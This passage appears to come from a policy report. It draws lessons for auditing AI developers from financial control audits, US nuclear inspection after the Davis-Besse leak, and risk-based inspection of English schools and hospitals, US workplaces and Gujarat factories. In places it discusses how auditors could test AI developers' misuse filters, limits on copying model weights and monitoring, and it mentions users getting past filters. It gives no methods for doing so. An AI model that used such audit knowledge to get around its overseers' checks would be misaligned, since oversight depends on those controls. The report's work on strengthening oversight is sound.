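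The audit risk model shares two weaknesses with the priority rule for AI audits: its inputs are guesses, and failures can happen together. For instance, a dishonest executive can create an error and also override the control that should catch it, so the PCAOB tells auditors to look specifically at controls over management override. The priority rule is for ranking audits when the number of days is fixed, while the audit risk model is for working out how much work a fixed level of confidence requires. An AI auditor who can't get more days could instead use the model to report how much risk remains after the work that was possible.

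### Using other people's tests and unchanged software

Auditors may use tests done by the company's internal auditors, by its other staff, or by outsiders working for its managers or its audit committee (the board members who oversee the audit), instead of doing all the testing themselves. How much of this work they may use depends on how competent and objective the testers are. They should not use the work of someone who is weak in either quality, however strong in the other. People whose main job is testing or compliance are normally more competent and more objective. As the risk attached to a control rises, auditors must do more of the testing themselves.

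The condition about risk is stricter than the priority rule, under which good checks by others reduce the value of an audit however large the potential loss. The stricter condition makes sense when the auditor is unsure how good those checks are. If an auditor believes that a red team catches 80% of defects but it really catches 70%, the auditor underestimates the expected loss by ten times as much on a control where the potential loss is ten times larger. An AI auditor could reasonably rely on the red team's results for moderate risks but directly test the controls against the worst harms.

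Auditors can also save work on fully automated controls through a method called benchmarking. These controls don't fail because someone is tired or careless, so an auditor can test one once and treat the result as a baseline. In later years the auditor need not repeat the test if the control has not changed and the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work. At the furniture chain, the auditor could look up when someone last changed the invoice software instead of testing it again.

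An automated control can still fail when its code has not changed. Software that calculates interest will produce wrong answers if someone enters the wrong rates in its table. A control may also have worked only because every amount in a file was positive, and it will stop working once the company starts recording credits there. Auditors therefore have to establish a new baseline from time to time. Benchmarking is most suitable for stable, purchased software that the company cannot alter.

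An AI developer has some controls of this type, such as a fixed limit on how much data anyone can copy out of the system that stores the weights. The method suits a learned filter less well, because users may find new ways around the filter even if its code stays the same. In either case, the auditor needs a reliable record of changes, because without one every earlier finding is in doubt. A few days of testing the developer's change records could therefore save many days of repeated tests.

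The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary the timing and type of their tests from year to year, so that companies can't predict them. Unpredictability matters at least as much in audits of AI developers, who could otherwise prepare only the product or filter they expect the auditor to examine.

### Cheaper audits, and what auditors still miss

*Audit fee trends from 2000 to 2014* found that audit fees rose after Sarbanes-Oxley and AS 2, fell after AS 5 in 2007, and did not change after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which had little effect on auditors' work. These results control for inflation, auditors' wages and other known influences on fees. The pattern suggests that the rules were responsible, though fees might have fallen after 2007 anyway, because companies had had three years to put their controls in order and auditors had learned how to test them.

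Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010) studied the switch from AS 2 to AS 5 in *The Regulation of Public Company Auditing*. They found that fees under AS 5 were lower on average than AS 2 benchmarks and matched companies' fraud risk, which fees under AS 2 had not done. Experience alone would lower fees, but there is no obvious reason why it would tie them to risk. Fees are an indirect measure, though, and don't show which controls the auditors tested.

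More recent figures suggest that starting the check costs much less than it once did. GAO examined 98 companies that became subject to it between 2019 and 2023 and found a median fee increase of $219,000, or 13%, in the first year. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies, and its finding is not directly comparable with the older study that found increases above 50%. Some companies also start paying for control tests a year early, which spreads out the increase.

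Small companies benefited less from the reform than large ones. Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) found in *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?* that small companies still paid proportionately more for the control audit.

Some people in the industry think unnecessary testing has returned. Representatives of auditors and companies told GAO that PCAOB inspectors, who review the work of audit firms, had been finding more minor problems and demanding more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently. One audit committee member said auditors at one company spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while fees grew from about $900,000 to $3 million. Fees in GAO's sample did not change significantly from 2019 to 2023, so this company may be unusual.

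Still, a cautious auditor will do an unnecessary test if an inspector may object to its absence and the client pays for it. Anyone who oversees AI auditors will have to accept omissions that the auditors justify well, or the auditors will spend scarce days on tests done to protect themselves.

The evidence on audit quality is less encouraging. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their published accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an unfavourable opinion on their controls, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 cases, or 28%.

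So even with legal backing, full access and a detailed standard, auditors gave no warning in most of these cases. But the studies do not show that AS 5 was to blame, because neither result compares the two standards. The auditors may have tested too few controls, tested the wrong ones, or tested the right ones and judged them too leniently.

### Companies without an outside check

In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from having an outside auditor check their controls, a requirement the SEC had spent years postponing for them. Their managers still have to assess the controls, so researchers can compare self-assessment alone with self-assessment plus an outside audit.

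Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated the exemption's savings and losses. They measured the savings by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014, according to the law blog freewritings.law (2018). The losses came from companies that misreported their controls, including some that neither disclosed nor repaired ineffective ones.

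| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies did not repair weak controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies did not disclose weak controls | $935 million |

The lost performance alone is almost twice the savings. The $935 million is harder to interpret, because that fall in share value would have happened anyway and was only delayed. People who bought shares in the meantime paid too much, but the sellers gained. Part of the fall may also reflect the same poor performance, so adding the two losses could count some of the damage twice. The savings figure covers only audit fees, but an audit also takes up the time of the company's staff.

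All exempt companies saved fees, but shareholders in only a fraction of them bore the losses. An auditor who could identify those companies in advance would prevent much of the damage at much lower cost than by checking every company. Those companies are hard to identify because they had declared their controls effective, and without an auditor's opinion even the researchers had to infer which declarations were wrong.

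Other evidence supports self-assessment. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examined companies worth less than $150 million. After managers of companies exempt from the auditor's check had to assess their own controls, the likelihood of material misstatements fell more at those companies than at small companies whose controls auditors checked. But auditors had been checking the second group since 2004, so those companies may have had less to fix. The result is good evidence that required self-assessment helps, but weaker evidence that an outside check adds nothing.

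SEC figures that GAO reports for 2014–2016 also show little difference. An average of 2.5% of exempt small companies corrected a material error each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies subject to the check. Newly listed companies with a temporary exemption had a higher rate, 4.0%. These rates count only detected errors, and exempt companies may have had more undetected ones because no auditor examined their controls.

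The argument resumed in May 2026, when the SEC proposed to require the auditor's check only at companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and five years of public reporting. The SEC estimates that 80.8% of companies filing on domestic forms would be exempt, but that they account for only 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Many of these companies are already exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that the plan would turn a temporary concession for new companies into a permanent default. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early November, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026).

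If the aim is to protect as much of investors' money as possible with few audits, a threshold based on share value is a sensible start, though it ignores how likely each company's controls are to fail. It would be a worse guide for AI, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, but a small developer with a dangerous model could harm people far beyond its investors.

### AI has no agreed measure of materiality

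The furniture chain's auditor used the $5 million threshold throughout, to rule out petty cash, to confirm that the finance director's comparison was precise enough, and to decide which weaknesses mattered. AI safety has no agreed equivalent. Auditors have no common scale for comparing one dangerous chatbot answer with the theft of a model's weights, or for deciding how many successful attempts to get past a filter are too many.

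A company's books are also supposed to list every account, and the company can generally overstate an account by no more than the amount it has recorded. An AI auditor may not have a complete list of the developer's models, and no recorded figure limits the harm a model could do.

Skipping tests of redundant controls is also riskier in AI. The finance director's comparison could deal with misdated sales on its own, but AI developers often combine a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter and later monitoring because none of them is reliable alone. Redundancy is then one of the aims, so the PCAOB's exception applies and the auditor has to test whether the layers work together.

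The rule on restricted access would transfer more easily to AI audits. If a company limits the scope of the work, a financial auditor must withdraw or state that no opinion is possible. This goes further than the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend. The rule has more force in accounting because larger companies need the opinion by law. A developer that has volunteered for an audit may lose little if the auditor withdraws.

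Even without a general measure, an AI auditor can set a threshold for a single audit, such as an untrained user obtaining complete working instructions for a pathogen before staff step in. The auditor can then work down from that threshold, as auditors of company accounts do, to identify which products could give such an answer, at what point someone could stop it, and which controls have to work. Another auditor might choose a stricter threshold and reach the opposite conclusion about the same controls, so readers could compare two developers only if their auditors had used the same one. The developer, who often pays for the audit, also has an interest in a lenient threshold. The auditor should therefore publish the threshold before testing begins, when nobody yet knows which choice would produce a favourable result.

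## Nuclear plants: inspecting what operators' own figures do not cover

Inspectors of US nuclear plants also have far more to check than they have time for. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a plant's operator typically writes several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. To keep the work manageable, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, has operators report a fixed set of safety figures every quarter. Its inspectors check those figures and focus on what the figures can't cover.

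The NRC introduced this system, the Reactor Oversight Process, in April 2000. Until the late 1990s, the agency rated each reactor about every two years and put the worst on a watch list. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long monitored the NRC, points out in *Reactor Oversight Process* that the list led to little more than observation. Dresden, a plant in Illinois, was on it for nearly eight of the old system's last ten years.

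### How a reported figure leads to an extra inspection

The process divides safe operation into seven "cornerstones": events that could start an accident, equipment that would limit one, barriers that hold in radioactive material, emergency preparedness, radiation doses to workers, radiation doses to the public, and security. Operators report nearly 20 performance indicators across these cornerstones, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The indicators include unplanned changes in power, failures of important equipment and leaks of cooling water.

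The NRC also carries out baseline inspections at every reactor, however good its record. Inspectors examine matters that no indicator measures well, check that the operator has reported its figures correctly, and review how the operator finds and fixes problems. Some of these inspectors work at the plant all year, and specialists visit from the NRC's regional offices.

When inspectors find a reactor safety problem, the NRC grades it by how much it raised the estimated chance of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The estimate comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the rates of equipment failure and human error in the known sequences of events that could lead to an accident.

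| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a reactor needs an emergency pump once in 1,000 years on average, and without the pump its other equipment fails to protect the core one time in 50. If inspectors discover that the pump was broken for a year, the chance of core damage was higher by 1/1,000 × 1/50, or 1 in 50,000, and the finding is yellow. If the pump was broken for only a month, the increase is 1 in 600,000 and the finding is white. The grade therefore depends on what else would have stopped the accident, and so does an auditor's decision about whether a control is a key control. For matters such as radiation doses and security, where core damage is a poor measure, the NRC uses other scales with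 the same colours.

The colours of the findings and indicators determine a reactor's place in a five-column chart, the action matrix. Reactors in the first column receive only baseline inspections. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, explains that the regional office adds scrutiny in the second and third columns and that NRC headquarters gets involved in the fourth and fifth. Because the NRC sets these responses in advance, it doesn't have to negotiate with each operator over whether a bad result deserves a closer look. But few reactors leave the first column. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* lists 87 of 93 reactors there for 2022 and the other six in the second. The system's success therefore depends mostly on whether indicators and baseline inspections detect problems.

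### The leak at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, received only green grades until March 2002, when workers repairing a cracked tube found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick, which engineers had not designed for that purpose, still held in the pressurised water. If it had burst, only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

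One of the indicators measured leaks of cooling water. It turns white when leakage reaches half the amount that a plant's licence allows.

| Leakage from an unidentified source | Gallons per minute |
|---|---|
| Limit in the plant's licence | 1.0 |
| Level at which the indicator turns white | 0.5 |
| Davis-Besse before mid-1998 | 0.06 or less |
| Peak in 1998–1999, mostly from a faulty valve | 0.8 |
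| After repair of the valve | 0.15–0.25 |
| Estimated leak from the tube beside the hole | 0.025 |

The leak that caused the damage was a twentieth of the level that would have turned the indicator white. Lowering the threshold that far would not have helped, because the measurements were so imprecise that results could change from positive to negative from one day to the next. A comparison with the plant's own history would have been more useful, because even after the repair, leakage was at least two and a half times its old level.

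The 1999 peak came before the new process began. If the process had been in force, the indicator would have turned white and the plant would have moved to the second column. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the NRC would then have sent inspectors to review how the operator had dealt with the cause. They might still have missed the crack, because the faulty valve caused most of the leakage and hid the smaller leak.

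After workers found the hole, the NRC moved Davis-Besse directly from the first column to a separate regime for reactors that have shut down with performance problems, skipping the other four columns. The regime's rules required a significant graded finding first. The plant did not yet have one, but senior managers moved it anyway. A special panel then supervised the plant for two years, until the NRC approved its restart in March 2004. By then the shutdown had cost the owner, FirstEnergy, about $640 million.

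### What the inspectors saw

The leak had left other signs. Boric acid clogged the reactor building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before. Staff cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month, but at times staff had to change them daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust in the filters, which meant that steel somewhere in the building was corroding.

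The NRC's resident inspectors knew about all of this and discussed the leakage in five consecutive reports that year. In spring 2000, while the plant was shut down for refuelling, the senior inspector also learned of boric acid on the lid itself. He neither followed this up nor told his supervisor, because he had reviewed the plant's programme against acid corrosion the year before and trusted it to deal with the problem. The NRC task force concluded that by then the resident inspectors had most, if not all, of the facts they needed to identify the leak, but nobody had put them together.

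Other inspectors came close to finding the problem. Inspectors twice checked that workers cleaning the coolers were safe from radiation, but did not check why the coolers were so dirty. In 2000 an inspector observed tests on a weld at the edge of the lid in the same week that plant staff filmed heavy deposits on the lid, and later could not recall seeing anything unusual. In 2001 a team reviewing how the plant fixed its problems chose its cases from short summaries, one of which mentioned boric acid leaking from openings around the lid. The team did not select that case, although in the full report plant staff had estimated the deposits at 15 gallons and described them as red-brown, a sign of corroding steel.

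The plant's own quality auditors praised engineers for cleaning the lid thoroughly in 2000, but workers had left some of the acid behind. The auditors had read the paperwork but had not inspected the lid or watched the cleaning or the video. An assurance map that recorded only that someone had audited the cleaning would have been badly misleading.

The NRC had also relied on a control that it rarely checked. In 1993 the industry argued that plant staff would notice boric acid on their regular inspection rounds well before a leak could do serious damage, and the NRC agreed. It had a procedure for inspecting plants' programmes against acid corrosion, but inspectors did not have to use it. They used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the NRC cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, six months before workers found the hole. In the priority rule for AI audits, this reliance amounts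 to assuming that *a*, the chance that other checks catch a defect, is close to 1. The NRC had evidence against that assumption at Davis-Besse, where acid had corroded parts of a valve. It penalised the plant in 1999 but never checked whether the plant had carried out all the improvements it promised.

Davis-Besse's reputation as a good performer made inspectors less likely to discover problems there. In eight of the nine years to 2001, the NRC spent fewer inspection hours at the plant than the average for single-reactor plants in the region. For about a year the plant had only one resident inspector, while regional managers were busy with plants already in trouble. Fewer inspections tend to produce fewer findings, which helps a plant keep its good reputation. The new process also limited inspectors to reporting issues of more than minor significance, so they no longer reported the leakage,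 which was below the limit.

But the new process was not the main cause. The corrosion probably began around 1996, and the NRC had also rated the plant highly under its older assessment methods.

### A risk estimate that left out corrosion

In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks in similar tubes, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February.

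NRC staff had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked tube would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such an accident would damage the core. Together, these give a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. The NRC would rate an inspection finding that added this much risk as yellow, and it would not normally approve a licence change that raised the risk by even 1 in 100,000 per year.

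Experts who advised GAO thought the true risk was even higher. The NRC's staff had considered only the risk that a tube might break off, not the risk that acid might eat through the lid. They also had not calculated how uncertain their estimate was, and the experts believed that doing so would have shown the figure to be of little value. NRC officials defended the estimate as acceptable because the plant would run for only seven more weeks. In a letter about GAO's draft, the NRC (2004) also objected that GAO's account was not balanced. GAO did not necessarily disagree with the decision to let the plant run, but it criticised how the NRC had reached and documented that decision.

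### More inspection after 2002, less from 2026

The task force made 51 recommendations, and NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two. The NRC required operators to examine reactor lids more thoroughly and trained its inspectors to recognise acid corrosion. It also told inspectors to review all of an operator's reports on plant conditions, look for trends, and search the previous five years for recurring problems. GAO expected the new guidance on lids and on operators' repairs to add at least 200 inspection hours per reactor each year. The task force also asked the NRC to consider an indicator for leaks that an operator had identified but not fixed, which would draw attention to persistent small leaks as well as large ones.

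GAO also wanted the NRC to assess each operator's safety culture, so that the NRC could notice a decline before equipment failed. The NRC refused at the time, saying this would draw it into managing the plants. GAO replied that the NRC could look for changes in an operator's performance without telling it how to run the plant. Some of the evidence at Davis-Besse would have been easy to collect. The number of engineers fell from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001. For about a decade, managers also put off work that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of the cost. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly ask how many people maintain a control and which repairs are overdue.

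In March 2026 the NRC approved new rules that, together with earlier cuts and planned changes to security inspections, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC cites improved safety at the plants, better technology, and instructions from Congress and the president. It still expects to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

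To justify the cuts, the NRC reviewed past inspection findings, indicators, emergency shutdowns and events that could have led to core damage. The record of emergency shutdowns is good evidence because shutdowns come to light however few inspectors there are. A fall in inspection findings is weaker evidence because less inspection usually turns up fewer problems.

*NRC adopts ROP updates* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that the NRC is also dropping some inspection procedures and moving their most important parts into others. Useful instructions can get lost this way. Before 2000, the NRC told inspectors who came to check welds to look for boric acid and rust on their way to and from the job. It left this instruction out when it rewrote the procedure for the new process.

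Security inspections will need only about half their previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). By 2028, the NRC will stop leading security drills at the plants and will instead observe drills run by the operators, who will have more control over how hard the test is. The NRC has told its staff to assess the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December 2028.

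### What auditors of AI developers could copy

The division between reported figures and inspections would be fairly easy to adopt. Each quarter, a developer could report how often staff loosened the misuse filter, how many products ran without it, and how long staff took to stop confirmed misuse. Auditors could check a sample of these figures against the raw logs and spend most of their time on what the figures don't cover, such as whether the filter withstands a new kind of attack. They should look into any sharp change in a developer's figures, even one within the agreed limit.

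Grading findings by probability would be much harder for AI systems. The NRC oversees about a hundred reactors that run on well-understood physics and have decades of operating records, yet its estimate for Davis-Besse still left out the most important danger. AI developers have no accepted model for estimating the yearly chance of catastrophe from a broken filter, and their systems change much faster than reactors do.

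An auditor could instead grade a failure by whether anything else would have prevented the harm. The grade might be green if another, recently tested control would have stopped the harm in time, and red if nothing would have. The auditor and the developer could agree beforehand on the consequences of each grade. For instance, a red finding could lead to an audit of every other control run by the same team. This scale is cruder than the NRC's, and auditors have less power to enforce the follow-up. The NRC can order a plant to close, although in the 28 years to 2004 it gave that order to an operating plant only once, after finding control-room staff asleep.

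The evaluators now embedded at some AI companies are the nearest equivalent of resident inspectors. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had good access to the plant, but they did not know what rust and boric acid together could mean, and their reports did not reach specialists who might have known. An embedded team therefore needs outside experts to consult about anything odd. The NRC task force also recommended continuing to follow up problems that are not yet serious enough to count as findings, and an embedded team could do the same. If engineers have to restart a monitoring system every few days and nobody knows why, the team should keep the matter open until someone finds the cause.

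## Schools, hospitals and workplaces: how well risk scores direct inspectors

The NRC inspected Davis-Besse less than similar plants while the plant had a good reputation, which turned out to be undeserved. One plant can't show how often inspectors make that mistake. English schools and hospitals, US workplaces and Indian factories offer better evidence, because inspectors there also visited many sites that had looked safe or that they had picked at random.

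### Schools that kept an old top grade

In 2012 the government exempted primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, had graded them outstanding, the highest of its four overall grades. It did this to reduce the burden on those schools. Ofsted could still visit an exempt school after a major change, such as taking on an extra age group, or if a risk assessment raised concerns. It based these assessments on complaints and on data about each school's performance, staff and circumstances. In 2018/19 Ofsted inspected 11% of the exempt schools.

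The exemption ended in November 2020, and normal inspections resumed the following September. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports that about 370 of these schools had a full inspection in 2021/22, on average more than 13 years after their last one. Ofsted had assessed their risk many times in those years but never found enough cause for concern to inspect them. The table compares their results with those of the 2,900 inspections Ofsted carried out during the exemption, when it needed a reason to visit.

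| Result | Inspections during the exemption, after a concern or a major change | Full inspections in 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|
| Still outstanding | 29% | 17% |
| Good | 51% | 62% |
| Requires improvement or inadequate | 20% | 21% |

About a fifth of the schools that Ofsted had a reason to visit fell into the two lowest grades, as did about a fifth of the others. If the risk assessments had worked well, the first group should have done much worse. The comparison is rough, because some of the earlier visits followed a change rather than a concern, some were not full inspections, and a few schools appear more than once.

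A fall from outstanding to good may mean little, because Ofsted had changed its criteria and 82% of the exempt schools had not been inspected under either of its two most recent frameworks. The new criteria are less likely to explain why 21% fell to the two lowest grades. Only 10% of all primary schools in England and 20% of all secondary schools had one of those grades at their most recent inspection, so a top grade from 13 years earlier no longer showed that a school was better than the rest.

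Ofsted first inspected the schools that had waited longest, and it warns that these 370 may not be typical. Results were better in the first part of the next school year, when 21% of the exempt schools Ofsted graded were still outstanding and 13% fell into the two lowest grades. The first year's figures therefore probably overstate how far exempt schools as a whole had declined.

Exam results were of some use. FFT Education Datalab's *Previously outstanding secondary schools* (2022) found that the new grades mostly matched schools' results for that year. But inspectors also marked down leadership and management at 19 of the 21 secondary schools that fell into the two lowest grades. Weak leadership may take years to affect exam results, but an inspector can notice it much sooner by talking to staff.

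### A hospital score that did no better than chance

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) oversees more than 30,000 providers of health and social care in England. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a tool to predict which hospital trusts (public bodies that each run one or more hospitals) were giving poor care. The CQC and the consultancy McKinsey chose about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, reports from whistle-blowers and the share of staff with a flu vaccination. A trust received 0, 1 or 2 points on each indicator, and its risk score was its total as a percentage of the maximum. With 150 indicators, a trust with five scores of 1 and four of 2 would have 13 points out of 300, or 4.3%. The CQC sorted the scores into six bands, with the highest-risk band starting at 7%.

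The CQC had committed to inspecting every trust whatever its score, so researchers could also see what inspectors found at trusts with low scores. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 inspections at 90 trusts. On average, the inspections began 77 days after the CQC published the scores.

| Risk score | Outstanding or good | Requires improvement or inadequate | Share with poor care |
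|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Inspectors found poor care slightly more often at trusts with low risk scores than at those with high ones. The scores put 47.6% of cases in the right group, compared with about 49% if 50 cases had been labelled high risk at random.

The scores were somewhat better at identifying the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 cases in the highest-risk band inadequate (22%), compared with 7 of the other 76 (9%). Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the CQC could not use the tool to set priorities, but that conclusion may be slightly too strong. If the CQC had visited the highest band first, it would have found inadequate trusts at more than twice the rate of later visits, though it would have missed more than half of them if it had visited only that band. The difference between the bands is uncertain,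 because one this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and Griffiths and colleagues had tried several ways of dividing the bands.

The study is also limited because the CQC may have used other information to bring some inspections forward and delay others, which could have made the scores look better or worse than they were.

Griffiths and colleagues could not tell why the scores failed, but suggest several possible reasons. The tool gave every indicator the same weight, however informative it was. Most of the data covered whole trusts, so figures from good departments could hide a bad one. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable, or may have measured aspects of care that no indicator covered. Better weights alone might not have fixed the scores. The CQC's previous tool used hundreds of weighted indicators, and according to *Wisdom of patients* it drew heavy criticism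 for the quality and timeliness of its data.

The CQC also had little to gain from an accurate risk score. Inspectors found poor care in about 80% of cases, so even a perfect score could only have raised that share to 100%. Targeting saves more work when problems are rare, but rare problems are also harder to predict.

### Workplaces where an inspection prevents the most injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partner agencies are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). One OSHA programme targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the US average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. More workplaces qualified than inspectors could visit, so OSHA chose some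 of them at random.

This allowed Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, to measure what the inspections achieved. They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Conversable Economist puts the benefit at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times the cost.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases, to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. It could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, the same researchers put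 the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade they examined, worth nearly $1 billion.

One weakness of OSHA's rule was that it used two-year-old injury rates. Workplaces can change in two years, and a single year's figures also depend heavily on luck. If 1,000 equally dangerous workshops each average two serious injuries a year, about 53 of them will have five or more in any given year by chance alone. An inspector who relied on that year's figures would visit those 53 first. Over four years, probably none of the 1,000 would average five or more a year. Johnson and colleagues tested a four-year average as one alternative to OSHA's rule.

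An injury rate also doesn't account for the size of a workplace. A workshop with 50 staff and ten injuries per 100 workers has five injuries a year, while a warehouse with 1,000 staff and four per 100 has 40. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either workplace, it prevents eight times as many at the warehouse. Some of the estimated gain may come simply from counting injuries instead of comparing rates.

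The doubling is an estimate from past data, and OSHA had not tried the method. Such a score can also be no better than the injury records behind it. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that choosing firms by injury rate alone misses those that report inaccurately low rates and those whose hazards have not yet caused serious harm. A machine learning model trained on the same reports would not solve either problem.

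### What inspectors in Gujarat knew

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested inspectors' judgement in the western Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories break pollution limits. The state's pollution board has too few inspectors to visit every factory as often as the rules require, so its staff decide where to go. The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 industrial plants. Half received extra inspections that the board could not direct at the plants it suspected. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, each of these plants was due one visit at the start of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters.

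The board's inspectors visited these plants more than twice as often as the others. At comparison plants, 61% of pollution readings were within the legal limit, and the extra visits raised that share by less than four percentage points. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the board chose itself.

Duflo and colleagues used these results to model how the board chooses plants and how the plants respond. In the model, half of the plants receive less than one visit a year, while those the board expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. When simulated, inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though this figure depends on the model being right.

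The board's staff also chose plants using information that wasn't in its files. At the end of the experiment, the researchers took their own pollution measurements at the plants and did not share them with the board. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) shows that, over the next year, comparison plants with pollution at least five times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than those within it, when the average plant received 1.4. The relationship was just as strong after the researchers accounted for the board's own recent readings, so its staff must have had other information. They may have noticed smoke, heard complaints or remembered earlier visits, but the study doesn't identify the source.

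Still, Duflo and colleagues describe the board's information as poor. In the year before the experiment, the board took a pollution reading at only about 40% of the comparison plants. J-PAL also notes that officials with discretion to choose their own targets may serve their personal goals instead of the policy.

In the supplement's simulations, a regulator that could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution did best by concentrating on the few plants that looked dirtiest. When it could observe 60%, it did better by spreading its visits, because signs of moderate pollution were more reliable and it could reach more plants that were able to clean up cheaply. An AI auditor with poor information should probably also start with the strongest warning signs. But the simulated regulator's goal is to reduce total pollution, so overlooking one plant matters little, whereas overlooking a single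 control at an AI developer could lead to the worst loss of all.

### When a ranking works, and whether AI audits qualify

These results conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. The school and hospital figures show how many problems inspectors would miss if they skipped places that looked safe. The studies of workplaces and factories measured whether well-chosen visits did more good than other visits. As the hospital scores suggest, a ranking can be good enough for deciding where to go first but far too weak to justify never visiting some places.

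Old data caused problems for both Ofsted and OSHA. The CQC's scores performed poorly even with recent data, so the data must also be relevant and accurate. AI developers have logs that are only minutes old, but they produce these logs themselves, and outside auditors often can't see them. Past audit results for AI systems become outdated even faster than schools' inspection grades. Outside auditors can therefore rarely rely on good, current data, although employee-level access would help.

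Johnson and colleagues also had many past outcomes to learn from, because their study covered tens of thousands of workplaces. The CQC had none when it designed its score, because its new style of inspection began the same month it published the first scores, so it chose the indicators by consulting people. AI auditors are in a similar position, and it will take them a long time to collect enough results.

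Suppose defects turn up in 40% of the controls that auditors call high risk and in 20% of those they call low risk. Under a standard sample-size formula, auditors would have to check about 160 controls, half from each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 30 working days per control, that would take about 4,800 working days, nearly ten times Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI. Many of the controls would have changed before the auditors finished.

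A score also has to predict the right outcome. Injuries can be counted, and OSHA exists to reduce them. The CQC was trying to predict a single rating that combined inspectors' judgements of many services, on matters from safety to leadership. If AI auditors trained a score on recorded incidents, it would mostly predict frequent, minor failures, such as users getting past a filter, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

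Auditors who rank by judgement can choose what to rank by, and the priority rule for AI audits uses the loss that an audit would prevent. The OSHA study suggests that they needn't worry much about predicting which audits will lead to repairs (*d* in the rule), because ranking workplaces by expected injuries did nearly as well as ranking them by the injuries a visit would prevent. This may not be true of AI developers if some fix problems much more readily than others.

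Finally, inspectors need a way to use what they know but can't easily measure. The pollution board's staff could act on a suspicion, but in the CQC's formula even the most worrying whistle-blower indicator could add only 2 points out of about 300, too few to move a trust up more than one band. AI auditors could reserve some of their days for following up tips and hunches.

The teams now embedded at OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to acquire this kind of knowledge, especially where they can talk freely to engineers. But most outside auditors have made few visits or none, while Gujarat's inspectors dealt with the same factories year after year. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse showed.

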